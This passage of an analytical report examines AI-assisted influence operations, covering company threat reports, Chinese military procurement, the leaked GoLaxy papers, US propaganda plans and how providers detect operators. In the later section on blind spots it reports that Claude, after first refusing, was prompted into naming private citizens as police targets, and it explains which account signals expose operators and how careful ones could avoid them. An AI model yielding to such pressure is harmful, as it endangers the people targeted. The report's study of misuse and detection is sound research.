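The companies have considerable discretion in applying the categories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations. It puts a Malaysian operation in Category Two because there was no evidence that it had reached real communities. It puts a Bangladeshi operation in Category Three, although Anthropic found no evidence of a wider audience there either. The difference between the two categories is therefore not always meaningful.

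The scale roughly indicates the number of people reached, which is one factor in the earlier formula for a campaign's total effect. It doesn't measure how much their opinions changed or how long the change lasted.

### Rybar's posts and sales proposals

Rybar is a network that publishes on Telegram and X. People with accounts linked to it used ChatGPT to write and translate posts, mainly in Russian, English and Spanish, that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West. Some of these posts appeared under Rybar's name, and others came from accounts that declared no connection to it.

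One batch of these posts comes close to an experiment on distribution. A user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The sample is small and the tweets were not randomly assigned to accounts, but differences in wording between tweets from the same prompt are unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold gap in views. OpenAI reasonably attributes the gap to the number of followers.

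The same user also asked for help with Rybar's business, including translating a list of services for clients and editing a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. Other requests concerned possible campaigns in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Madagascar. The proposals included local agents and large events as well as online activity, and the most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

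OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched these proposals. The proposals may have been little more than sales documents, in which case ChatGPT was used to persuade a client rather than voters.

OpenAI mentions no refusal in the Rybar case. Perhaps those requests were harder to recognise as misuse, since translating a list of services looks like ordinary office work, while the request about Takaichi named the victim and explained how to deceive the public.

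### What operators used the models for in 2026

Writing short posts is still a common use. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The people behind one group wrote comments and made images that blamed data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills, and they seem to have worked for a private company with provincial government clients. The other group attacked American tariffs and technology policy.

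Both groups also used ChatGPT to edit work reports, and the first wanted code to automate its accounts. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying, whom the user in the Takaichi case also described harassing. Most posts got little or no response, and OpenAI rated the activity Category One.

Other operators used AI to promote an institution they had built mostly by other means. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI sampled 36 articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* confirms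 that the institute listed at least three current or former Council experts who had never heard of it.

The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts for the institute, reply to other people's posts, make logos for a dozen Telegram channels, and summarise what those channels had published. The website's articles and country reports did not come from OpenAI's models. The appearance of expertise was most valuable to the operation, and the operators got it by stealing real scholars' names and work. OpenAI rated the operation a low Three because typical posts got few views, although some of the Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

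The most successful operation that OpenAI has caught so far used ChatGPT even less for propaganda. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian group that worked through a Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center. The group apparently controlled the think tank through an invented director, and the local staff did not know that they were working for Russians. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the group creating content for the campaign. One exception, reported by Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, is that the group also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents.

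OpenAI rated this operation a Five. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one of its rumours, which spread in Bolivia during anti-government protests in May. In a fake audio clip, an employee of the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. A rumour about the water supply ought to meet less resistance than an election message. The government's public denial shows that officials took the rumour seriously, but not how many people believed it or acted on it.

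The rating is also poor evidence of what ChatGPT can do for a propagandist. The think tank's staff produced most of its original research themselves, and the fake audio may have come from another AI tool. The Chinese groups in the June report relied on ChatGPT for much of their content but received the lowest rating. These few cases can't establish a pattern, but they fit the argument that distribution and trust matter more than easily produced text.

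OpenAI's October report also covers an Iranian operation that invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The articles often attracted few comments, but OpenAI rated the operation a Four because legitimate outlets had published them. Johnson writes that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above a One or Two, but six of the seven ratings the company published in its February, June, August and October 2026 reports are Three or higher.

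Anthropic's September report contains more examples of planning. People working in or for three Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude to support what they called "soft war" or "cognitive warfare". Claude produced campaign plans, operating manuals and databases of targets, as well as propaganda in six languages. In the Malaysian case, a Turkish technology company used Claude to build software for profiling voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The software also managed about 1,000 fake accounts.

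In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts and posts for a radio station founded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and advised the operator on which staff to dismiss. Claude refused to help when the operator wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

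An Iranian opposition network in exile copied a real activist's Telegram account, had Claude learn the activist's style from about 8,400 posts, and used Claude to discuss politics with the activist's contacts in Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, these people did not realise that they were talking to an AI-assisted impostor. The network held conversations instead of sending single messages, and it posed as someone the contacts already trusted. Experiments and theory suggest that both advantages are important. Anthropic has not measured whether the operation changed anyone's mind.

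The table compares ten of these operations:

| Operation | What the model did | Feelings or weaknesses targeted | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi (China) | Refused to plan; edited status reports | Discontent over living costs and immigration | None given |
| Rybar (Russia) | Wrote and translated posts; helped with proposals | None reported | High Three |
| Data centres and tariffs (China) | Wrote comments, made images, edited work reports | Worry about electricity bills | One |
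| Burke Institute (Russia) | Wrote posts, made logos, summarised channels | Trust in experts | Low Three |
| Latin American think tank (Russia) | Mostly wrote internal reports | Fear of losing water, in one rumour | Five |
| Invented journalists (Iran) | Helped to pitch articles | None reported | Four |
| Propaganda institutions (Iran) | Planned, wrote and administered | None reported | Three |
| Malaysian voter profiling (Turkish company) | Built software, rewrote news | Divisions over race, religion and royalty | Two |
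| Central African radio (Russia) | Wrote scripts, managed staff | Hostility to France | Four |
| Copied activist (Iranian exiles) | Held conversations, profiled people | Individual psychological profiles | Two |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a company that sold influence campaigns and had Claude decide when its fake accounts should comment on, like or share real users' posts. The accounts could therefore respond to events without a person directing each one, which is a small part of what Schroeder and colleagues expect from AI swarms.

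Google's reports are more general. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that influence operators had not yet achieved any breakthrough with AI. The May edition (2026) described a shift by attackers from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of generative models. That description covers hacking as well as propaganda, so it does not show that influence operations had become more effective.

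### Psychological tactics and cognitive biases

The companies report no request in any of these operations to exploit a named cognitive bias, such as anchoring or loss aversion. Most operators started from a political grievance and asked for text that expressed it. The Malaysian platform, for instance, searched for places where people already disagreed about race or religion, which requires more knowledge of the country than of psychology.

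The most explicit request for psychological tactics came from operators, probably in China, who posed as a consulting firm. They had ChatGPT draft emails offering paid work to American state officials and policy analysts. They wanted the emails to flatter the recipients, with subject lines that created urgency and used "subtle psychological cues". OpenAI suspects the operators were trying to recruit people for a foreign intelligence service. It found no evidence that anyone replied, and could not confirm that the operators had sent the emails.

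A surveillance case in Anthropic's report comes closer to matching a tactic to a person. An operator aligned with the Chinese government wanted informants who could report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude helped identify people who might be vulnerable because of money problems, separation from their families or political disillusionment. It then drafted messages in Syrian Arabic and checked whether they suited the target's psychology. These vulnerabilities are personal circumstances rather than cognitive biases, but they may be more useful to a recruiter because a debt, unlike the fear of losses that almost everyone shares, gives a particular person a reason to accept an offer. Claude declined some of the most serious requests, including help with covert interrogation.

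Fraudsters use emotion more systematically than most propagandists. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human operators then used ChatGPT to write and translate manipulative messages that pressed the men for larger and larger payments. The scammers' records suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI could not verify this. Commercial fraud may be where criminals learn fastest which manipulative tactics work, because they find out within days whether a message produced a payment, while a propagandist may never learn whether a post changed a vote.

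Many influence operations also exploit well-known biases without the operators asking the model to do so. In Kenya, an operator had Claude write batches of 50 tweets meant to look like spontaneous public support for a minister. Such tweets rely on people's tendency to follow the majority. Russian state media staff used Claude to pass claims through several outlets so that the claims seemed independently confirmed, which combines repetition with a false appearance of agreement. Propagandists used both methods long before language models existed, and they don't need to study psychology to keep using them.

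The companies' evidence is also weak on this question. Operators may receive psychological tactics without asking for them, since Akbulut and colleagues found that a hidden goal was enough to make Gemini use more manipulative cues. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the tactics in some of the messages but do not count cues across an operation's output. An operator may also have planned the psychological tactics elsewhere. In the Kenyan case, the operator had settled the core messages before using Claude, which mainly produced more of them and made them sound natural.

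### Evidence of uplift

Anthropic often describes a model's contribution as labour that the operator would otherwise have had to hire. For example, it estimates that the Iranian manuals and plans would have required a fully staffed office. The estimate is plausible, but it covers only the work of producing the documents. An operator who could not use Claude to write a manual might have managed without a manual. Large propaganda organisations existed before language models, and some of their paperwork may never have made a campaign more effective.

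Wack and colleagues' peer-reviewed study of a Russian-linked news site offers better evidence, because it compares the same site before and after its operators adopted a language model. Still, this comparison cannot fully separate the model's effects from those of other changes, such as changes in the site's budget, its staff or the news.

Even if the model caused the whole 2.4-fold increase in output, the site's influence did not necessarily grow as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site goes from publishing 10 articles a day to 24, while its 1,000 readers still read two articles a day each. The total number of articles read stays at 2,000 a day.

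In one of Anthropic's cases, a French advertising agency used Claude to write or rewrite political stories for about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them. Despite this volume, most of the articles that Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest from real people. The operation might have found more readers later, because it was young when Anthropic banned it and its operators wrote the articles partly to improve the sites' search rankings, which takes time.

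The Russian state media staff, by contrast, already had television, radio and Telegram channels, so an editor who became more productive with a model could immediately put more material in front of an audience. Even so, the only post for which Anthropic gives a view count had about 2,000 views, and Anthropic could not tell what share of the outlets' output involved Claude. It found that content reached the widest real audiences when state media distributed it, which supports the earlier expectation that experts with an established audience gain more than novices.

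### Blind spots in the companies' reports

A company can report only the operations it detects, and skilled operations are presumably harder to detect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 clumsy and 20 skilled operations use a model, and that the company catches half of the clumsy ones (40) and a tenth of the skilled ones (two). Skilled operations would make up about 5% of the cases it caught, although they were 20% of the total. A reader who relied on its reports would underestimate the share of propagandists using AI who are skilled.

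The choice of which cases to publish skews the sample in the other direction. Anthropic states that its cases are "the most notable and novel" it has found, not typical misuse. The published operations may therefore be less skilled than those that escaped and more ambitious than most of those the company caught. Which effect is larger is unclear, so these reports are not a sound basis for estimating how often influence operations succeed.

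Early bans also reduce an operation's measured reach. Anthropic often detects an operation while its organisers are still preparing it, and may close their account before they find an audience. A low Breakout rating can mean that the ban worked, that the campaign would have failed anyway, or both. Once the organisers use the text outside Claude, Anthropic has to rely on public posts and information from other firms to track its spread.

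Operators can also use several companies' models, so each company may see only part of an operation. One Russian user in OpenAI's February report edited an image that seemed to come from Google's Gemini. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about people who had returned to its service after earlier bans.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in detection, because their developers cannot see how others use them. The user in the Takaichi case described the use of open-weight models as a systematic part of China's operations, but OpenAI learned of this only because the user had ChatGPT edit the reports. The most disciplined operators would not make that mistake. Leaked documents from contractors such as GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, are another source of information about such work.

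Much of the evidence of impact comes from the operators, who write for superiors or clients. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify these figures, and the platform existed partly to produce artificial views. The status reports that Chinese and Russian operators polished with ChatGPT are similarly weak evidence of impact.

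The companies also have an interest in looking good in their reports. A refusal suggests that their safety training works, a ban suggests that their monitoring works, and a small audience suggests that the harm was limited. OpenAI had a more direct interest in its June report. One of the Chinese groups criticised the data centres that OpenAI depends on, and accounts connected to the other falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI concedes that public concern about data centres is legitimate and that the operations had almost no effect. It still presents the operations as an attack on "democratic AI", a phrase that also describes its own business. Readers could easily conclude, wrongly, that foreign groups invented most of the opposition to data centres.

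Anthropic admits that in one Chinese surveillance case, Claude first refused to help but, after further prompting, named ten private citizens as targets for police control. In another, it complied over many sessions. A research group that tracks the Wagner Group gave Anthropic the tip that led to the Central African case. Outsiders can check part of the evidence, including websites, hashtags and published articles. But only the companies hold the conversations, so outside researchers cannot check how often a model refused, or how many similar requests it accepted from people who were never caught.

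## What state, military and contractor documents show

AI companies can see a propagandist only after the propagandist opens an account. Procurement notices, military wish lists and contractors' papers can show what governments wanted before then and whom they were willing to pay. These documents are much weaker evidence of what a system can do. A tender for software that predicts public opinion shows that an officer wanted it, but not that a supplier delivered it, that it worked, or that it changed anyone's opinion. A contractor's sales presentation is hardly better evidence, since the contractor has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

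### China's cognitive domain operations

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, treats the "cognitive domain" as a field of conflict alongside land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. This domain consists of the emotions, perceptions, beliefs, values and reasoning behind people's decisions. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes cognitive domain operations as the PLA's main concept for fighting in it. Chinese military theorists want these operations to erode public morale, influence leaders and weaken alliances in peace and war, partly by exploiting weaknesses in human cognition. The concept is about as broad as NATO's definitions of cognitive warfare. It can include air and naval exercises around Taiwan meant to convince the Taiwanese that resistance is futile.

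The doctrine is evidence of intent, and the PLA's requests for proposals, which are public invitations for companies to bid, are evidence of what it wants to buy. Probasco and colleagues, who work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, collected more than 9,000 requests related to AI from 2023 and 2024. These cover everything from translation to submarine detection, and the researchers did not count how many concern propaganda. Several of those they describe do:

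| What the PLA requested | What it should do |
|---|---|
| "Intelligent deepfake system" | Build a library of samples from public video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, and swap faces in videos |
| Portable deepfake systems | Work in Tibet, or alongside translating loudspeakers and drones that address crowds |
| Deepfake detector | Recognise altered faces, using four detection models and three test datasets |
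| Gathering of "cognitive domain information" | Use language models to analyse targets' online activity in depth |
| Social engineering simulator | Test ways of manipulating people into revealing secrets |
| Cognitive operations platform | Map online communities and simulate how messages and opinions spread through them |

The request for "cognitive domain information" comes closest to the fear that a model will identify a particular person's weaknesses. It shows that the PLA wants this capability, but experiments on tailored messages suggest that the benefit could be small. The simulation platforms face a harder problem because simulated audiences have been unreliable in tests. Software that can "predict how opinion evolves", as specified in a tender, would therefore be difficult to build.

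Most of the PLA requests in CSET's collection have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for experiments and prototypes. The collection leaves out classified purchases, so the PLA may have more advanced systems. The collection is also hard to check, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers withhold references to individual documents.

Probasco and colleagues also give an example of cognitive targeting that China has already carried out. China published the names and identification numbers of nearly 20 Taiwanese officers whom it accused of spreading separatist propaganda. Such an operation requires stolen or leaked data and a willingness to threaten people, but no language model and very little knowledge of psychology.

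### The market for managing public opinion

The PLA increasingly turns to commercial suppliers for AI because China's traditional defence companies have struggled to develop it. For propaganda, it can draw on a large industry that developed to serve officials within China. In *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), Ohlberg, a China researcher at the German Marshall Fund, traces much of the industry's growth to a 2016 directive that required government bodies at every level to respond promptly to "public opinion incidents". An incident that gets out of control can damage an official's career, so courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices pay companies to watch for online criticism.

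Many of these companies also sell software that distributes talking points to people who post comments on the government's behalf, assigns them tasks and evaluates their work. The software can satisfy its buyer without changing anyone's mind, because the buyer mainly has to show a superior that the office responded.

Some local authorities, even in small cities with few international contacts, now also want to monitor Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts on them. Ohlberg thinks language models could be especially useful for this work because few of the industry's skilled staff write well in foreign languages. This fits the earlier expectation that models would mainly help states by doing work that requires fluent writing. But most of the systems she examined still depend on human operators.

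Several of the more advanced companies came out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institution. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes how the academy trains researchers and then spins off firms that sell their technology to the state. One of these firms, GoLaxy, is the best-documented case of a contractor trying to automate propaganda, because its internal documents leaked.

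### The GoLaxy leak

In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to files in Chinese. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein first took it for spam, then recognised it as a leak from a Beijing company. He brought in Brett Benson, a political scientist who reads Chinese and was very sceptical at first. The 399 pages include sales pitches, software designs, staff plans and client reports. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that the source was apparently an employee angry about pay and working conditions.

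GoLaxy denied running a network of fake accounts or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections, and said it was independent of the government. But after the Times asked for comment, GoLaxy began removing references to its national security work from its website. Former US officials told the Times that American intelligence had confirmed GoLaxy's work for Chinese security agencies. Axios could not verify the papers, which were not yet public, for its article *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Vanderbilt has since released them in an archive, Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*.

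All this makes it likely that the papers are genuine, but a genuine sales pitch can still contain false claims. A 2020 plan in the papers gives GoLaxy's security department a sales target of 42 million yuan (about $6 million), divided among five salespeople, three of whom the company had yet to hire. Schneier (2025) notes in *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* that financial targets and competitive bids shape this business as much as ideology does.

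### What the company had built

GoLaxy's main propaganda product was a system called GoPro. The company advertised four functions: following political events, identifying influential people, helping to write content, and distributing it through fake accounts. GoLaxy's standard example was the dispute over Hong Kong's national security law in 2020. The company claimed to have identified more than 3,000 main participants and over 100 opinion leaders from about 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong.

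The pitches contradict each other about how far the work had progressed. In one, GoLaxy told senior academy officials that the Ministry of State Security, military intelligence and other agencies were already using parts of GoPro. In another, apparently from about the same time, the team admitted that it had no state funding for the project and had taken only the "first step" of a long march. The team had "several hundred" fake accounts. A plan for 2021 put off finding the system's core users until 2022 or 2023, which suggests that the agencies in the first pitch were not yet regular customers.

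The same plan set the team's goals for the year: ten patents or software registrations, ten academic papers, an open-source platform and four new lines of research. None of these goals measures whether a message persuades anyone. The team was largely a laboratory seeking promotion and grants, so the targets would make sense for it.

GoLaxy's progress report on Hong Kong describes a plan to profile 200,000 of the city's estimated 750,000 Twitter users by sex, age, occupation, location and education. The software design adds follower numbers, activity, keywords and topics. The company advertised "group psychological profiling", and newspapers have described its profiles as psychological, but this information is similar to what advertising agencies use and does not reveal which biases a person is prone to.

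A research proposal among the papers makes more ambitious use of psychology. It lists conformity, the desire for consistency, and reactance (the urge to resist pressure) as tendencies worth studying, and calls for analysing targets' "psychological vulnerability". GoLaxy's researchers were explicitly interested in exploiting known biases, unlike most of the operators whom AI companies have caught. But they also relied on weak research. The proposal reports that stimuli too faint to notice can bring people with extreme political views closer together, a claim closely related to the flag experiment that failed to replicate in Many Labs.

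The proposal's history is also unreliable. It credits Cambridge Analytica with an important role in Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004, though the consultancy was founded in 2013 (its parent company is older). A contractor who believes the exaggerated claims about Cambridge Analytica may spend a client's money trying to reproduce methods that never worked as advertised.

In another proposal, the researchers wanted to study how to get platforms' recommendation systems to deliver GoLaxy's messages without users or platforms noticing. If that worked, the company would no longer need a large following of its own. The proposal contains goals but no results.

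Most of the dated papers come from 2020, 2022 or 2023, so they can't show much about modern language models. The writing tools in the early pitches continue a text, suggest source material or reword a draft. GoLaxy later announced on its website that it had begun using DeepSeek's models. The older papers describe a system designed before those models existed, but some press accounts combine the papers with the announcement and describe fake people already powered by DeepSeek.

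### Taiwan

GoLaxy collected far more information about Taiwan than it needed for its profiles of Hong Kong users. According to Taipei Times (2026), its database contains 170 detailed files on politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every inhabitant. It also covers 75 political parties, 13,000 religious groups and nearly 24,000 civic organisations. For instance, users can look up which politicians are organising campaigns against China in a particular place.

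One project was to sort people mentioned in the news into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 people in each category. An attacker could use such a list to decide whom to approach. Another involved at least 100 virtual characters who would speak Mandarin, Taiwanese and English. The Taipei Times reports that GoLaxy created these characters, whereas The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes them only as planned.

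In a weekly report on Taiwan from 1 December 2023, six weeks before the presidential election, GoLaxy counts 634,448 items of online content, about 540,000 of which are reactions such as likes, shares and comments. Most of the report is conventional political commentary on rallies, polls and quarrels between candidates. At the end, GoLaxy advises mobilising an "internet army" against the ruling party's claim that its main opponents would sell out Taiwan. This advice is clear evidence of intent, but the report doesn't record whether anyone followed it.

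In the report, GoLaxy also predicted that the third candidate, Ko Wen-je, would lose his supporters to the two larger parties and probably become marginal. He won about 26% of the vote. GoLaxy got this wrong despite monitoring hundreds of thousands of items, but one wrong forecast is weak evidence about its judgment, and human pundits make many of them too.

### Clients, accounts and the 117 members of Congress

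In March 2026, Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research organisation that studies Chinese influence, published its own analysis of the papers. The Online Citizen reports that a project overview names clients including China's internet regulator, the Taiwan Affairs Office, a technology commission of the Central Military Commission, and PLA Unit 61716, which oversees psychological operations against Taiwan. The list comes from GoLaxy itself, but the former US officials' statements make it more believable. The list is fairly good evidence that the company sold something to the state, though it doesn't show what Unit 61716 bought or whether the unit used it.

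Doublethink Lab also looked for the fake accounts and confidently attributed four to GoLaxy, far fewer than several hundred. Two of the four were connected to the personal accounts of GoLaxy engineers. The others may have escaped detection, disappeared since 2020 or never existed. Ohlberg reports that the known accounts were at an early stage of development and that GoLaxy struggled to create convincing personas on platforms such as Facebook. Each account also takes effort to make look human, which limits the savings from automation.

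The most repeated number in coverage of the leak is 117. The New York Times reported that GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress, and that all those listed were Republicans. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) instead mentions at least 117 sitting lawmakers. The Online Citizen describes a dashboard with data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had 535 voting members. It is unclear from the published accounts whether someone mistook the number of a Congress for a number of people, or whether GoLaxy had both a list of 117 and a larger database.

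Either figure sounds more alarming than it should, because members of Congress have public biographies, voting records and social media accounts, and the papers do not show how much GoLaxy had beyond that. Its 2024 design for a dashboard on the US election relies heavily on public sources, such as ABC News, opinion polls and official campaign finance records. Former officials told the Times they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy influence operation in the United States. Goldstein and Benson, in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), also place the company's active operations in the Indo-Pacific, though they think it was preparing to expand.

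The evidence that these efforts had any effect is even weaker. During the pandemic, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's response. Public opposition to the lockdowns grew anyway, and the government eventually abandoned them. In Taiwan, the party that China opposed kept the presidency in 2024 but lost its majority in parliament, and former officials and experts disagree about whether Chinese influence contributed. Voters had many other reasons to turn against a party that had governed for eight years, so the result can't show whether GoLaxy's advice mattered.

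### American plans

Other countries also want such tools. An Oxford University survey that GoLaxy's researchers quote found organised manipulation of social media in 28 countries by 2017. The most explicit recent US document is a wish list from Special Operations Command, which oversees the country's special forces. *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to “Suppress Dissenting Arguments”* (Biddle, 2025) reports that the command hopes to buy the listed technologies within five to seven years. The command wants groups of AI agents with specialised roles to "increase the scale of influence operations" abroad.

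The command says that the internet moves too fast for its personnel to keep up, and that the software could help it to "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". A spokesman confirmed that it was pursuing AI for this purpose but added that US policy requires human oversight and decision-making. These aims conflict, because an officer who checked each reply before release would bring back much of the delay the software is meant to remove. If the officer approved only the general instructions, he or she would not know exactly what the agents told people.

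Some of the requested functions go beyond persuasion. *Military Pursues AI Systems To Suppress Online Dissent Abroad* (Niño, 2025) quotes further passages that The Intercept (2025), which published Biddle's article, found in the document. The command also wants access to the "profiles, networks, and systems" of people who try to discredit its messages. Breaking into a critic's computer might silence the critic without showing that the original message was convincing.

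The same passages describe "comprehensive models of entire societies" on which planners could test scenarios. The PLA's cognitive operations platform has much the same purpose, so two rival militaries want to rehearse campaigns on simulated populations. The five-to-seven-year horizon suggests the Americans do not think they can buy a satisfactory version yet.

Biddle calls the effectiveness of AI propaganda an open question. He cites a 2024 study in the journal PNAS Nexus in which text from language models was nearly as persuasive to Americans as real covert propaganda from foreign states. This suggests that an older model could replace propaganda writers but not improve on them, which is consistent with the command's emphasis on scale.

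Other American publications argue for such tools without showing that any exist. JSOU's *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025), from the special forces' university, argues that military doctrine should include real-time analysis of public sentiment and replies to deepfakes. CSIS's *Channeling Augustus*, from a Washington research organisation, supports offensive influence operations run by AI agents but opposes using them on Americans. US law and Pentagon policy already generally forbid military propaganda aimed at Americans. Biddle points out that it is difficult to guarantee that Americans won't see such propaganda online, where a post written for readers in one country can easily reach another.

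Each side uses the other to justify its plans. JSOU's paper calls for using AI to gain superiority over Russia and China, while GoLaxy's pitch opens by claiming that the West is waging an opinion war over Hong Kong, Xinjiang and the pandemic. Officials on either side could therefore spend more on AI propaganda because their rivals are doing so, even if neither side has evidence that it works.

### Using biases against intruders

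Network defenders also want to exploit human biases. IARPA, which funds advanced research for US intelligence, runs a programme called ReSCIND to study how intruders' biases could be used against them. An intruder in an unfamiliar network has to guess which machines matter and whether their files are real. A defender can add decoys and arrange them so that the intruder's biases lead them to waste as much time as possible. For instance, an intruder who has spent six hours on a decoy server may continue because of the time already spent. This is the sunk cost effect, which was small in the Many Labs replication project.

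Before the programme began, Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, who later managed ReSCIND, and her colleagues studied such methods by having more than 130 professional security testers attack test networks. Some of the networks contained decoys, and the researchers told some of the testers that they might encounter deception. The combination of decoys and a warning hindered the attackers most. Unlike warnings about AI persuasion, which protect the person who receives them, this warning helped the defender, presumably because testers who knew about decoys also began to doubt the real machines.

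This is manipulation by Google DeepMind's definition. A defender who asked a language model to plan it would be requesting a covert deception meant to make particular people fail. This sounds worse than a request for a few partisan comments, although most people would consider it legitimate to mislead a burglar about where the safe is.

If a developer removed research on biases from a model, network defenders would lose useful help, but an intruder could still steal files without knowing any psychology. Other defences have similar needs. For example, testing the PLA's deepfake detector requires datasets that include convincing fakes.

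Outsiders can also misread defensive research. GoLaxy's proposal includes a table of American projects on psychological warfare, several of them from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One was a competition to detect automated accounts on Twitter, and another aimed to block attempts to trick people into revealing passwords. GoLaxy's researchers cited both as reasons for China to build its own propaganda system.

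## Safeguards outside the model: monitoring, company rules, law and prepared audiences

Removing research on biases from a model would hinder defenders as well as attackers, so much of the protection against AI propaganda has to come from outside the model. Companies can monitor their customers and restrict how they use the models, legislators can ban some kinds of manipulation, and people can learn to recognise manipulation. An attacker who runs an open-weight model in private escapes the companies' monitoring and rules.

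### How companies detect an operation

A model decides whether to refuse based on one conversation, but an investigator can examine everything an account has done and compare it with other accounts. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes the pattern of activity in one of the Chinese groups that the company banned in June. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs (services that hide a user's location), asked for short comments and cartoons about American policy, edited work reports, and wanted help designing systems to monitor social media. Few innocent people do all of these things, though many do one or two.

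The value of combining such signals can be calculated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one account in 100,000 belongs to an influence operation. Using a VPN to reach a service that is unavailable in one's own country is 20 times as common among these accounts as among others. Writing batches of political comments in the voices of different people is 50 times as common, and editing a status report about fake accounts is 1,000 times as common. If the signals are independent, each one multiplies the odds:

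odds after = odds before × 20 × 50 × 1,000

The odds that an account belongs to a propagandist start at 1 to 100,000. After the first two signals they are 1 to 100, so a company that banned every account with both signals would ban about 100 innocent users for each propagandist. After the status report the odds are 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. Real signals overlap, so the true figure would be lower. The innocent users could include Chinese dissidents, who also need VPNs and may write political posts in several languages.

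Once an account looks suspicious, investigators search for its output elsewhere. In the Takaichi case, OpenAI found an X account that posted the campaign's hashtag in November 2025. The account's only earlier activity was nine replies from that January attacking the dissident Li Ying and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The ChatGPT user had also named both as targets in reports. The user had mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a name that is the logo of a site OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese propaganda network. Similarly, the investigation that uncovered the false Burke Institute began with AI-generated social media posts.

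Much of this monitoring depends on operators being careless. The operators who approached American officials claimed to work for a consultancy in Hong Kong, but they wrote their prompts in the characters used in mainland China and worked mainland office hours. Some workers in the Cambodian romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". An operator who kept administrative work off the service would remove the most incriminating signal in the calculation above.

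### What happens after a ban

A banned operator can open a new account. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that OpenAI exposed in October 2024. A year later, people connected with it were again using ChatGPT to write material aimed at Africa and the United Kingdom. They also tried other companies' tools to make videos for YouTube and TikTok, but OpenAI could not confirm which models they ended up using. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes this use of several models as increasingly common.

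One company's ban is therefore more effective if other companies hear about it. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI publishes its findings partly so that the rest of the industry can use them, and that it gave the authorities information about the Russian and Iranian operations it exposed in October 2026. Companies also pass tips to each other privately, as in the Kenyan case. But sharing works best with details that identify an operator, such as email addresses and payment records, and privacy law and commercial caution make companies reluctant to hand these over.

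A ban also cannot remove what an operation has already published. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says the operatives behind the October cases reported that news outlets had repeated their false stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one. OpenAI's own check found that stories planted in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. Correcting those stories is up to editors, who may not know they were deceived.

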